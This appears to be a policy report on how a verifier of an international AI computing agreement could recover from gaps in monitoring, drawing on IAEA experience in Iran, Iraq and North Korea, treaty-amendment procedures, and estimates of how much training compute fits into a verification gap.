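Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, the IAEA had installed cameras and other monitors in Iran that went beyond ordinary safeguards. In February 2021, Iran stopped carrying out that agreement, along with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The cameras kept recording, but the recordings stayed in Iran, where inspectors could not view them. Both sides intended the IAEA to use them later to restore continuity of knowledge. This record was already incomplete.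 The Institute for Science and International Security (2022) notes a gap from June 2021 to January 2022 in what the IAEA knew about a workshop making parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

In June 2022, Iran asked the IAEA to remove its monitoring equipment, and inspectors put 27 cameras and two other instruments into sealed storage. The IAEA (2022) said it could no longer hope to be fully confident that Iran would declare all the centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate it had produced since February 2021.

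That November, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) described what recovery would involve. Inspectors would first confirm that the stored recordings were genuine and complete, and compare them with Iran's declarations. Iran would hand over all its related records, and inspectors would use additional access to check them. Even then, they would have great difficulty confirming the inventory for the five months since the cameras had stopped. They could eventually establish a new baseline, but could not rule out that activity after June 2022 had been at a very different level from what they had seen before.

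The IAEA had become more pessimistic by September 2025. Its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) said the agency would not be able to restore continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, heavy water and ore concentrate.

Inspectors had kept much better track of enriched uranium, because they still had regular access to the enrichment plants. That access ended when Israel, later joined by the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), so only 8 kilograms depended on an estimate.

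Inspectors regained some access after Iran and the IAEA reached an agreement in Cairo that September. By November, inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, as IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* reports, but the IAEA (2025) was still asking to see the bombed sites and the enriched uranium. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, and the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. Since then, inspectors have had access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

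| Subject | When inspectors last verified it | The IAEA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge manufacture; production of heavy water and ore concentrate | February 2021 | It cannot restore continuity of knowledge |
| Enriched uranium | May and June 2025 | It cannot say how much there is or where, and wants access urgently |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never | It does not know the plant's exact location |
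| Bushehr power plant | Autumn 2026 | Routine inspections continue |

Iran told the IAEA about the Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but cancelled because the attacks began. In November 2026, the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

In the same report, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The Iranian news site Tabnak points out in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) that this does not prove Iran has diverted any of it. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's director general has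 proposed a gradual return of inspectors, but Iran has ruled out regular monitoring in present circumstances.

Inspectors have a more recent baseline for Iran's uranium than for its centrifuges. If they returned, they could weigh and sample the uranium and compare the result with the figures for 13 June 2025, but a shortfall would be hard to interpret. If they found 400 kilograms of the most enriched material, for instance, the other 40.9 kilograms might be under rubble, scattered by the bombing or hidden. They have had no reliable total for centrifuges since early 2021, so counting the machines that Iran showed them would establish only a minimum.

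### What an AI verifier could reconstruct

A verifier of AI computing would also need a trustworthy measurement from before the gap and records from during it. It would have to consider whether the break that caused the gap could have let the prover falsify those records. The table covers the case where the break let the prover forge its chips' attestations.

| Evidence | What it can show about the gap | Could the same break have falsified it? |
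|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Whether the declared chips still exist | Yes, if the chips reported their own presence; no, if inspectors counted them by hand |
| Power records | Roughly how much computing took place | No, but an operator could edit its own meter logs |
| Network records | Whether many chips worked together, and how much data left the building | No, if separate taps made the record and the verifier holds its fingerprints |
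| Saved training checkpoints | How a declared model developed | Yes, if only the chips' signatures vouch for the dates and contents |
| Partial re-running of declared work | Whether that work produces the declared results | No, if the verifier uses hardware without the flaw |

A hand count shows where the chips are today, but an operator could have moved them and brought them back. Comparing the count with the chipmaker's sales records would help reveal missing chips. Power records are the closest equivalent to the electricity data that inspectors used in South Africa. Copies held by someone other than the operator, such as the power company, are best, although a government might be able to alter those too.

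A checkpoint is a copy of a model that the operator saves partway through training. To test a declared training run, the verifier could pick two consecutive checkpoints, repeat the training between them, and see whether the result matches the second. A prover that had invented the checkpoints would probably fail. However, a prover might design code or data to pass such a partial test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting these tricks as an unsolved research problem.

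Re-running also covers only declared work. To find the rest, the verifier has to compare the declared jobs with all the computing the chips could have done, which requires great precision. A fleet of 100,000 chips provides 39 million chip-days of computing in 390 days. A prohibited run on 2,000 chips for 100 days uses 200,000 chip-days, or about 0.5% of that. If the verifier's estimate of total computing could be wrong by 2%, the margin of error would be nearly four times the size of the run. For Baker and colleagues, predicting how much power a given job should draw is another open problem.

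Accounts that each covered fewer chips would be more revealing. If the fleet occupied ten buildings of 10,000 chips each, a prohibited run in one building would take up 20% of its capacity for 100 days, which would be hard to miss. A prover could spread the run evenly and use only 2% of each building, but the chips would then have to exchange large amounts of data between buildings. Network records are therefore most useful for detecting the kind of cheating that is unlikely to show up in power records.

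Verifiers could also still interview staff about the period when the check was not working, but Baker and colleagues note that the value of interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie. South African staff spoke to inspectors after their government had decided to disclose its nuclear weapons programme. A verifier should not expect the same candour from employees of a government that is still hiding something.

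The South African records also suggest where an AI operator's accounts would be weakest. Operators have a financial reason to measure the computing time they sell, but less reason to keep careful records of idle chips, failed runs and small internal experiments. A prover could report hidden work as any of these, so an agreement should require records of them too. It should also set a long retention period. The two flaws in Apple's boot ROMs existed for nearly eight years before they became public, so a five-year rule like the one for nuclear records could leave the verifier without evidence from the first three years.

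### Why a trained model is harder to recover than uranium

Even a complete reconstruction may not undo a violation. Inspectors who find hidden uranium can remove it, but the owner of a prohibited model can hand over one copy and keep another. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up one or two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it leaves the original unchanged, so there is no equivalent of the uranium-235 balance to show that a copy is missing.

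The closest nuclear parallel to a model is a weapon design. The IAEA could trace South Africa's weapons-grade uranium, but it could not be certain that nobody had kept a copy of the drawings. This was tolerable because a design is of little use without the uranium. A model is similarly useless without chips, but running it takes far fewer chips than training it. A verifier might notice if a state offered a prohibited model to millions of users, but would probably not notice if a few hundred officials used it.

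In South Africa, inspectors considered a weapon component destroyed only if rebuilding it from the remains would be no faster or cheaper than starting from scratch. By that standard, deleting a model is not enough if its owner keeps the training data, the code and the knowledge of which methods worked, because these would make it much easier to train the model again.

Secret training is less worrying than secret uranium enrichment in one respect, because a model loses its advantage once permitted models become more capable, whereas highly enriched uranium remains usable for as long as anyone is likely to want it. If AI develops quickly, the effects of a secret training run may fade within a few years. But an agreement that slowed AI development would keep a prohibited model valuable for longer.

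### A procedure for closing the gap

The parties should settle the procedure before any break occurs, because afterwards a guilty prover would have every reason to dispute each step. A workable version, based largely on the two nuclear cases, might look like this:

| Step | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1. Date the gap | The last evidence that the break could not have falsified, and proof of when the repaired check covered nearly all chips |
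| 2. Preserve the records | Logs, checkpoints and replaced devices under joint seal, with fingerprints of all files in the verifier's hands |
| 3. Obtain a declaration | The prover's signed list of every chip, job and trained model from the gap |
| 4. Set a new baseline | A hand count of the chips, matched to serial numbers and sales records |
| 5. Test the declaration | Power and network records from outside the operator's control, random re-runs, and interviews |
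| 6. Resolve discrepancies | A documented explanation for each one, by an agreed deadline |
| 7. Issue a finding | A statement of what the verifier has confirmed, what is merely consistent with the records, and what it cannot exclude |

Preserving the records is the most urgent step, since an operator can delete a year of logs in minutes. Seals alone are not enough. The recordings from Iran's cameras have been under IAEA seals since 2022, but they are in Iran, where inspectors cannot reach them. An AI agreement could require operators to send encrypted copies of their logs abroad every day, with the key split so that neither side could read them alone. The parties would need to agree on who could release the prover's half of the key if the prover refused.

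The prover should make its declaration before it learns what other evidence the verifier has. Otherwise, it can adjust its account to fit the power records or a whistleblower's report. After the declaration, inspectors should first investigate the discrepancies that could conceal the worst violations, as they did in South Africa when they prioritized highly enriched uranium over low-enriched uranium.

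The parties also need a rule for when to stop investigating. They could add the unexplained computing to the margin of error and compare the total with the smallest training run that the agreement prohibits, which is 200,000 chip-days in the example. If the total is below this figure, the verifier can close the gap with reasonable confidence, at least for the declared chips. If it is above, inspectors should continue until the remaining records no longer reduce it or the deadline passes, because more investigation after that will only delay a decision.

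At that point, the parties have to accept that they may never know whether the prover trained a prohibited model. If the prover withheld or destroyed records it had promised to keep, the others can reasonably treat this as a violation in itself. If it cooperated fully and the evidence is too imprecise, punishing it would discourage honest states from reporting breaks. The others would do better to resume normal verification, keep the gap on record in case a whistleblower comes forward, and plan for the possibility that the model exists.

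## Strengthening inspections under the existing treaty

When inspectors' rights are too weak, the parties have to change the rules instead of the equipment. Each state would have to ratify a new treaty, usually through its parliament, so it may be quicker to use powers the existing treaty already grants, or a procedure in it for changing details without ratification.

### Who has to agree

| Route | Who must agree | Whom it binds |
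|---|---|---|
| Reinterpreting a power already in the treaty | The body that applies the treaty | Every state whose agreement contains the power, though a state may dispute the new reading |
| A governing board's decision to change a standard text | The board, then each state that has the old text | Only the states that accept the new text |
| Amending a technical annex by a simplified rule | A council of member states, with no objection from any party; otherwise a conference of all parties | Every party, including those that voted against |
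| A decision by a standing bilateral commission | Both parties | Both parties |

A board may use more than one of these routes at the same meeting, as the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors did in 1992.

### The IAEA Board's decisions of 1992

In July 1991, the IAEA's Board of Governors condemned Iraq for failing to declare nuclear material and activities. Under its safeguards agreement, each state accepts safeguards on "all" its nuclear material in peaceful use, and the governments that negotiated the standard text had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material the state had reported. Even so, inspectors had spent two decades mostly checking declared material at declared sites, and many people believed that the IAEA had no right to do more.

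The agreements also let the IAEA request a special inspection if it considers that the state's information and explanations, together with routine inspections, are not enough for it to fulfil its responsibilities. Inspectors must first consult the state, and can then ask to see places outside the normal list, even if they do not expect to find nuclear material there. A British minister explained that there was no fixed period of notice, and that the Board could call on a state to act without delay if the matter was urgent (Hansard, 1992).

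In February 1992, seven months after condemning Iraq, the Board reaffirmed that the IAEA could carry out special inspections and get access to additional information and locations. The Board expected to need these inspections only on "rare occasions", according to the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992). States did not have to sign anything new, because their existing agreements already gave the IAEA this right.

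Inspectors also needed to know where to look. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, had told the Board in December 1991 that no inspectorate could search a whole country blindly. He wanted the agency to consider information from the media and national intelligence services, as long as its staff examined it critically.

At the same February meeting, the Board asked states to supply design information earlier. According to the Arms Control Association, a 1976 rule let a state wait to supply it until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into a new facility. By then, the building might be nearly finished. The new rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the information as soon as the state decides to build the facility or authorises its construction.

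The IAEA could not make this change just by reinterpreting the text, because the old deadline was in the Subsidiary Arrangements, the technical documents in which the IAEA and each state agree how to carry out that state's safeguards agreement. The IAEA had to ask the states one by one to amend them. Iran did not accept the new rule until February 2003, eleven years after the Board's decision.

In June 1992 the Board sent back proposals for states to report their imports and exports of nuclear material and equipment, and asked the IAEA's staff to revise them. States could report voluntarily in the meantime.

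### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The first serious test of the reaffirmed power came a year later. Inspectors had found signs that North Korea's declaration of its nuclear material was incomplete, and wanted to sample waste at two undeclared sites, which they had chosen with the help of satellite images from another government. The samples would have helped them work out whether North Korea had secretly separated plutonium, and how much.

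On 25 February 1993, the IAEA Board of Governors decided that access was "essential and urgent". North Korea announced on 12 March that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported the country to the UN Security Council on 1 April, but the inspectors did not get the samples.

The legal procedure took only 35 days from the Board's demand to the report to the Security Council. It also left other governments better informed than they had been about Iraq, where inspectors had visited declared sites for years without learning of the hidden programme. But North Korea kept its secret by openly refusing the inspection and accepting the consequences. The best-known special inspection that did go ahead took place in Romania in 1992, at the government's request.

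### The measures of 1995

In December 1993, IAEA staff began Programme 93+2, a review of safeguards that they hoped to complete in two years. They separated the proposed measures that existing agreements already allowed from those that needed new legal authority. The second group became the Additional Protocol.

The Board accepted the plan for the first group of measures in June 1995, and the Arms Control Association dates their start to January 1996. One was environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and a laboratory looks for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The particles can reveal undeclared work even after the state's staff have cleaned the room. The IAEA also introduced remote monitoring and inspections without notice at important measuring points in declared facilities. Its analysts began to assess each state's nuclear programme as a whole instead of one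 facility at a time.

These measures let inspectors learn more from the places they could already enter, such as a declared laboratory, but sampling did not entitle them to enter an undeclared building next door.

The IAEA can change its own methods without amending any agreement. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a revised procedure for deciding where to concentrate inspections. Analysts identify the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, estimate how long each would take, and give more attention to the faster ones. By mid-2025 they had applied the procedure to 45 states. In almost all of them, the expected number of inspections and other visits stayed the same or fell.

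A few states still deny that the IAEA may look for undeclared activities without an Additional Protocol. They argue that the Board's decisions in the early 1990s concerned particular countries, and that some were only chairman's summaries. These objections seem weak, because safeguards agreements of this type are substantively identical and the Board has also used a chairman's summary to handle a case of non-compliance. Reinterpretation confirmed the IAEA's right to look, but it did not give inspectors enough routine access to be confident that a state has no undeclared material. The IAEA's own policy is to report that conclusion only for states that have an Additional Protocol.

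### The small quantities protocol

In 2005, the Board closed a different gap, this one in small quantities protocols, which are additions to the safeguards agreements of states with little or no nuclear material. The Arms Control Association gives the main limit as 1 kilogram of plutonium, or larger amounts of uranium, with none of it in a reactor or other nuclear facility. Under the standard text of 1974, a state with such a protocol did not have to report its material, and the IAEA suspended its right to inspect, so inspectors had no direct way to check that the state still qualified.

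The Board agreed in June 2005 that these protocols weakened safeguards, and in September it approved a new text that restored inspections and required states to provide an initial report of all nuclear material and early design information for any planned facility. According to the IAEA, 76 states had protocols in force at the time and another 12 had signed them.

The Board alone could decide which text to offer new applicants, but each state with the old text had to agree to the change in an exchange of letters. Many were slow to do so. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 15 states still had the old text at the end of 2024. Four of them then accepted the new one, leaving 11 at the end of 2025, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad.

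Most of the states that delayed have no nuclear industry, so the risk is usually small. Saudi Arabia was an exception, because it kept the old text until the end of 2024 while building its first research reactor. The IAEA now puts pressure on the remaining states by refusing to draw any conclusion about whether their nuclear material is in peaceful use, much as a verifier might stop accepting attestations from unpatched machines.

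### Changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals that need the closest control in an annex that states can amend without ratification. After a state proposes a change, the 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council supports the change and no party objects in the next 90 days, the change is approved. It takes effect for every party 180 days after the director-general announces the approval. If any party objects, the conference of all parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.

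States first used this procedure to extend the lists, known as schedules, after attackers used an unlisted nerve agent to poison a former Russian intelligence officer and his daughter in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018. Using a poison as a weapon was already illegal, but states did not have to declare production of an unlisted agent or open it to routine inspection.

| Date | Step | Months since the poisoning |
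|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose additions | 7 |
| January 2019 | The Executive Council supports them | 10 |
| November 2019 | The conference approves them, along with additions proposed by Russia | 21 |
| June 2020 | The new entries take effect | 27 |

The conference had to decide because Russia, which had made its own proposal, objected to the other one. Without that objection, the new entries could have taken effect in about October 2019. Russia delayed the change by about eight months but could not have blocked it alone. The simplified procedure therefore gives a suspected violator much less power than a rule requiring unanimity would.

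The convention's negotiators excluded the most intrusive powers from this procedure. States cannot use it to change the rules on challenge inspections, which let one party demand an inspection of another at short notice. Changing those rules requires a full amendment, which any party can block by voting against it. The parties to an AI agreement would probably insist on a similar limit. For example, they might let a council update the list of approved monitoring devices, but not decide which buildings inspectors may enter.

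In June 2018, less than four months after the Salisbury attack, a special conference of the convention's parties also voted by 82 to 24 to let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Previously, the inspectors could establish only whether someone had used chemical weapons there. A joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations had been responsible for identifying attackers until November 2017, when Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. A state investigating a suspected chemical attack on its own territory can also ask the OPCW to help identify the attacker.

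Russia argued that this went beyond the convention and required an amendment. The Syrian government of the time refused to deal with the new investigation team, which began work in June 2019. The team relied on samples, documents and witnesses it could get without Syria's help, and in April 2020 it concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks. The vote had allowed inspectors to identify who carried out an attack, but it gave them no new right to enter Syrian bases.

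### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has one of the strongest procedures for changing a treaty without ratification. Once the protocol controls a chemical, the parties can tighten the limits on it through an adjustment. If they try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. It binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the UN formally notifies them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

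At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties both adjusted and amended the protocol. The adjustment required them to phase out the main ozone-damaging chemicals by 2000, instead of just halving their use. It took effect for every party about eight months later, in March 1991. The amendment, which covered additional chemicals, took effect after 25 months, in August 1992, and at first bound only the minority of parties that had ratified it.

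In 2007 the parties used another adjustment to bring forward the phase-out of some of the replacement chemicals by ten years. Governments submitted proposals in March and reached agreement in September, and the change became binding in May 2008.

An AI agreement might use adjustments like those in the Montreal Protocol to change the amount of computing that a party may use without declaring it. That limit would need regular tightening as AI systems came to need less computing power. But governments may be less willing to accept binding majority votes on security than on refrigerants. Montreal Protocol adjustments also change only the size of a limit that a state has already accepted, and do not let inspectors into new places.

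### Standing commissions

The two parties to a bilateral treaty can set up a permanent commission to settle technical disputes in private. The commission for New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, could change the detailed inspection procedures as long as the changes did not affect the parties' substantive rights and obligations. Its decisions did not need ratification, but both sides had to agree.

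An earlier commission handled a dispute over the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. In early 1975, the United States complained that the Soviet Union was operating an air-defence radar during missile tests, which might have been a way to secretly develop a forbidden system. The activity soon stopped, but the two governments took more than three years to agree on a rule about such tests, finally doing so in November 1978.

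A commission can do nothing if one party refuses to meet. The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Their commission was due to meet in Cairo in November 2022 to discuss restarting them, but Russia called off the meeting just before it began. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty three months later, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without any further inspections.

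### How long the changes took

The starting points in this table differ, so the times to a decision are only roughly comparable.

| Change | Starting point | Months to decision | Further months to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special inspections reaffirmed | Board condemns Iraq, July 1991 | 7 | None, but North Korea refused access a year later |
| Earlier design information | Board condemns Iraq, July 1991 | 7 | 132 until Iran accepted |
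| Safeguards measures under existing authority | Board condemns Iraq, July 1991 | 47 | 7 |
| New small quantities protocol | Board recognises the weakness, June 2005 | 3 | More than 240, with 11 states still on the old text |
| Naming those responsible for chemical attacks | Joint UN body closes, November 2017 | 7 | 12 |
| New entries in the chemical schedules | Salisbury poisoning, March 2018 | 21 | 6 |
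| Montreal adjustment of 2007 | Governments submit proposals, March 2007 | 6 | 8 |
| Rule on radar use in missile tests | United States complains, early 1975 | About 45 | None |

The last column depends mainly on whether each state has to consent separately. The changes to the chemical schedules and the Montreal adjustment took effect everywhere within eight months of a decision, because every party was bound unless it left the treaty. The IAEA Board approved the new small quantities protocol faster than either, but it could not impose the protocol on states, and more than 20 years later some still have not accepted it.

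### Iran and modified Code 3.1

A state that has accepted a change may later reject it. While Iran accepted modified Code 3.1, the IAEA held it to the new deadline. In a 2005 report, the IAEA criticised Iran for sending design information about underground construction at Esfahan only after digging had begun.

In March 2007, the Security Council imposed further sanctions on Iran. The next day, Iran announced that it was suspending the code, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions*. It went back to the 1976 rule, which let it wait to submit design information for a new plant until six months before the plant received nuclear material.

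Iran argued that the change had never bound it because its parliament had not ratified it. Ford (2012) replies that parliament had ratified the safeguards agreement, whose Article 39 allows changes to the Subsidiary Arrangements only by agreement with the IAEA. He adds that most of the practical details of safeguards everywhere are in such arrangements, so the whole system would collapse if states could drop them at will. The IAEA likewise said, in a statement quoted in a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2009), that a state cannot modify the arrangements alone and that the agreement has no mechanism for suspending them.

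The IAEA's legal adviser told the Board in March 2009 that Iran's action was inconsistent with its obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements. But he found it "difficult to conclude" that following the old rule was in itself a breach of the safeguards agreement, according to a Gareth Porter article reposted in Mercille's *Iran nuclear program* (2009). Legal scholars also disagreed about whether the arrangements were binding. Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) summarises a debate in which James Acton compared them to contracts and Dan Joyner thought they might have no legal force.

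Ford's argument about Article 39 seems more convincing, since a deadline that one side can cancel alone would hardly be an agreement. Even so, the dispute gave Iran a respectable legal excuse when it told the IAEA in September 2009 that it was building an enrichment plant near Qom. Under the new rule, it should have reported the plant as soon as it decided to build it. The United States said that construction had begun before March 2007, which would have been a violation even on Iran's reading of its obligations.

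Iran applied the new rule again under the 2015 nuclear agreement but stopped in February 2021. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States complained in a joint statement in June 2026 that Iran was still not applying it (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). This lapse may be one reason inspectors know so little about the new plant at Isfahan.

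Iran has since challenged the inspections themselves. In June 2025, its parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The IAEA's director general answered that a national law cannot create obligations for the agency, and that the safeguards agreement remained in force. A year later, the IAEA's Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand information and access, according to Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026). Iran still refused, saying that normal inspections were "materially impracticable" while it was under attack, according to PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026).

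An AI agreement could remove one of these excuses by stating, in the main text that parliaments ratify, that technical decisions bind every party and that no party may suspend them on its own. It could also require a state that disputes a decision to obey it until an arbitrator rules. These terms would make it easier to show that a state had broken the agreement, but inspectors would still need that state's permission to enter.

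## Which recoveries are fast enough for an AI agreement

A repair is fast enough if it is complete before a violator can do serious harm. The parties can roughly estimate that deadline, because training a large AI model takes a lot of computation and a chip can do only so much in a day.

### How much computing fits into a gap

An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume that they do useful work 40% of the time. If the prover in the running example diverted its whole fleet of 100,000 chips to a prohibited run for 60 days, they would perform:

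100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ operations

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 model took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The fleet would need about 145 days to perform that many. A 60-day gap would therefore be too short for such a training run, but the 390-day blind period in the earlier example would be long enough for two.

These figures are sensitive to assumptions about the chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) assume lower-precision arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. On those assumptions, each chip does about 2.5 times as much work, and the run would take about 58 days.

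More chips and better algorithms also shorten a training run. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The table applies that trend to a model as capable as Grok 4, using the original assumption of 40% utilisation.

| H100 chips | Days with 2025 methods | Days one year later | Days two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
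| 10,000 | 1,450 | 480 | 160 |
| 100,000 | 145 | 48 | 16 |
| 200,000 | 72 | 24 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 5 | 2 |

Progress is not always this steady. According to the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another improvement of that size would reduce 145 days to 20. Restricting research into algorithms, as Scher and colleagues want, might slow the trend, but the parties to an agreement would have to verify those restrictions too.

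The top row of the table represents a site about the size that a state might hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and might miss smaller ones. In a summary of their paper, *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), they say that active concealment may raise this limit. A site just below 10 megawatts would need about four years to match Grok 4 with 2025 methods, but only 160 days with methods from two years later. The parties would therefore have to shorten their repair deadlines as algorithms improved.

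An agreement might also prohibit much smaller runs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that 100,000 H100s would exceed in about seven hours and 2,000 in about two weeks. No repair could prevent a violation that quick. But the limit is low partly as a safety margin, since Scher and colleagues do not expect models trained below it with current algorithms to be dangerous. Matching Grok 4 would take 500 times as much computation as the limit allows. The deadline for a repair should depend on how long it takes to train a dangerous model, which may be much longer than it takes to exceed the limit.

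A violator could also use the chips to give an existing model more computing time to reason, which Daley notes can add new capabilities without another training run. A violator that already had a capable model could therefore benefit from the first day of a gap in verification.

### How quickly AI is improving

The harm also depends on how far ahead of others a violator could get. One measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the hardest software tasks that an AI system can complete in about half of its attempts. IFP, a US think tank, wrote in August 2026 that the time horizon was doubling roughly every seven months.

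That is close to the average since 2019, but recent progress has been faster. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the research organisation METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although it later lowered some recent scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at about four months in May 2026. The next table assumes a four-month doubling time and shows how much the fleet of 100,000 H100s could compute in gaps of three lengths.

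| Gap | Operations | Runs the size of Grok 4's | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 1.2 times |
| Six months | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 | 2.8 times |
| Two years | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 5 | 64 times |

The last column assumes the trend continues, which is least certain over two years. With a doubling time of seven months, the two-year figure would be 11 times instead of 64. A violator working secretly on part of its fleet would probably also progress more slowly than the whole industry does now.

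Recovery time can usefully be compared with the lead between the two main rivals. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. During a six-month gap in verification, China could secretly close most of that lead, or the United States could nearly double it. Either government would probably consider such a change serious, while a one-month gap would matter much less.

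A month-long recovery may not always be so harmless. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. In IFP's most worrying scenarios, large jumps in ability would then come every week or even every day.

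The evidence that this has begun is mixed. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models started a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP also thinks that full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress. The parties could plan for a six-month deadline now and agree on what evidence would shorten it to one month.

### How long an agreement would last

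Proposals for slowing AI vary widely in how long the slowdown would last. In September 2026, Amodei wrote of gaining an extra year or two. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that could be extended by two years. Scher and colleagues want an open-ended halt, possibly lasting decades, until researchers can develop superintelligence safely.

The 390-day blind period would take up 53% of a two-year agreement, 21% of a five-year one and about 4% of a 30-year one. A short agreement can therefore survive only if repairs are quick. A single slow repair does less damage to a long agreement, but a long agreement will probably have more breaks, and each may be more dangerous than the last as algorithms improve.

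IFP suggests a form of pacing without a fixed length. Governments would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to cause severe risks, and companies that passed an agreed threshold would have incentives to move computing power to safety work or useful products. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. A gap in verification would matter most after a company had crossed the threshold, so the parties could accept slower repairs before then.

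### The paths compared

This table collects the intervals from the cases and examples in earlier sections. They start when someone reports the flaw or an event exposes the weakness, so they exclude any time the break went unnoticed before that. The last column gives the shortest of the three gaps that the repair would fit into.

| Path | Time to first fix | Rollout time | Whose consent is needed | Repeatable? | Shortest gap it fits |
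|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke keys on the verifier's own list | Under a day | 1–5 days | The verifier's | Yes | One month |
| Put new keys in existing chips | 2 months | 5 months | The issuer's and the prover's | Yes, while the root secret is safe | Two years; six months if the verifier rejects old keys early |
| Patch microcode or firmware | 3–12 months | 2–6 months | The maker's, any other signers' and the prover's | Yes | Six months at best |
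| Install spare verification devices | None, if in storage | 2 months | Both sides' | Once for each stored design | Six months |
| Add network taps | None, if designed beforehand | Weeks or months, as a target | The prover's | Yes | Six months, if it meets the target |
| Replace the AI chips | 4–22 months | 9 months, using all new production | The maker's and the prover's | Yes, at full cost each time | Two years at best |
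| Reinterpret an existing inspection power | 7 months | None in law | The governing board's | Only within the treaty's wording | Two years |
| Change a technical annex or limit by vote | 6–21 months | 6–8 months | A majority's | Yes | Two years at best |
| Approve a new standard text that each state must accept | 3 months | Over 20 years | Each state's | Yes, but slowly | None |

A one-month deadline is realistic for containing a break but rarely for repairing it, because only revocation can be done in that time and it does not restore the missing evidence. If a few keys have leaked, the verifier can inspect those chips and issue new keys. If the flaw affects the whole fleet, the parties can do little within a month except restrict the chips or switch them off.

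Six months is enough for repairs that engineers have prepared in advance. The fastest patch in the table would take about 135 days: 83 to make the fix and 52 to get it to the typical machine. A slow one would take up to 18 months. Swapping in spare devices would easily fit within six months, and installing network taps might, although nobody has yet shown that crews can install taps that quickly across a large fleet.

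Two years is long enough to replace the AI chips if the correction is small. Correcting the boot ROM would take four months and replacing the fleet another nine, for a total of 13 months. If engineers had to redesign the security circuits, the total could reach 31 months. Adding verification features to existing chips might be quicker. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that this would take one to two years if the authorities already knew where the chips were. But engineers would first have to develop the features, which could take another two to five years.

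How quickly inspectors' rights can be repaired depends on who has to agree. A vote that binds every party can take effect within about two years, but a change that each state must accept separately takes far longer. These timings come from treaties with many members. An agreement between two states would need only two acceptances, so it might recover much faster, or never if one state refused.

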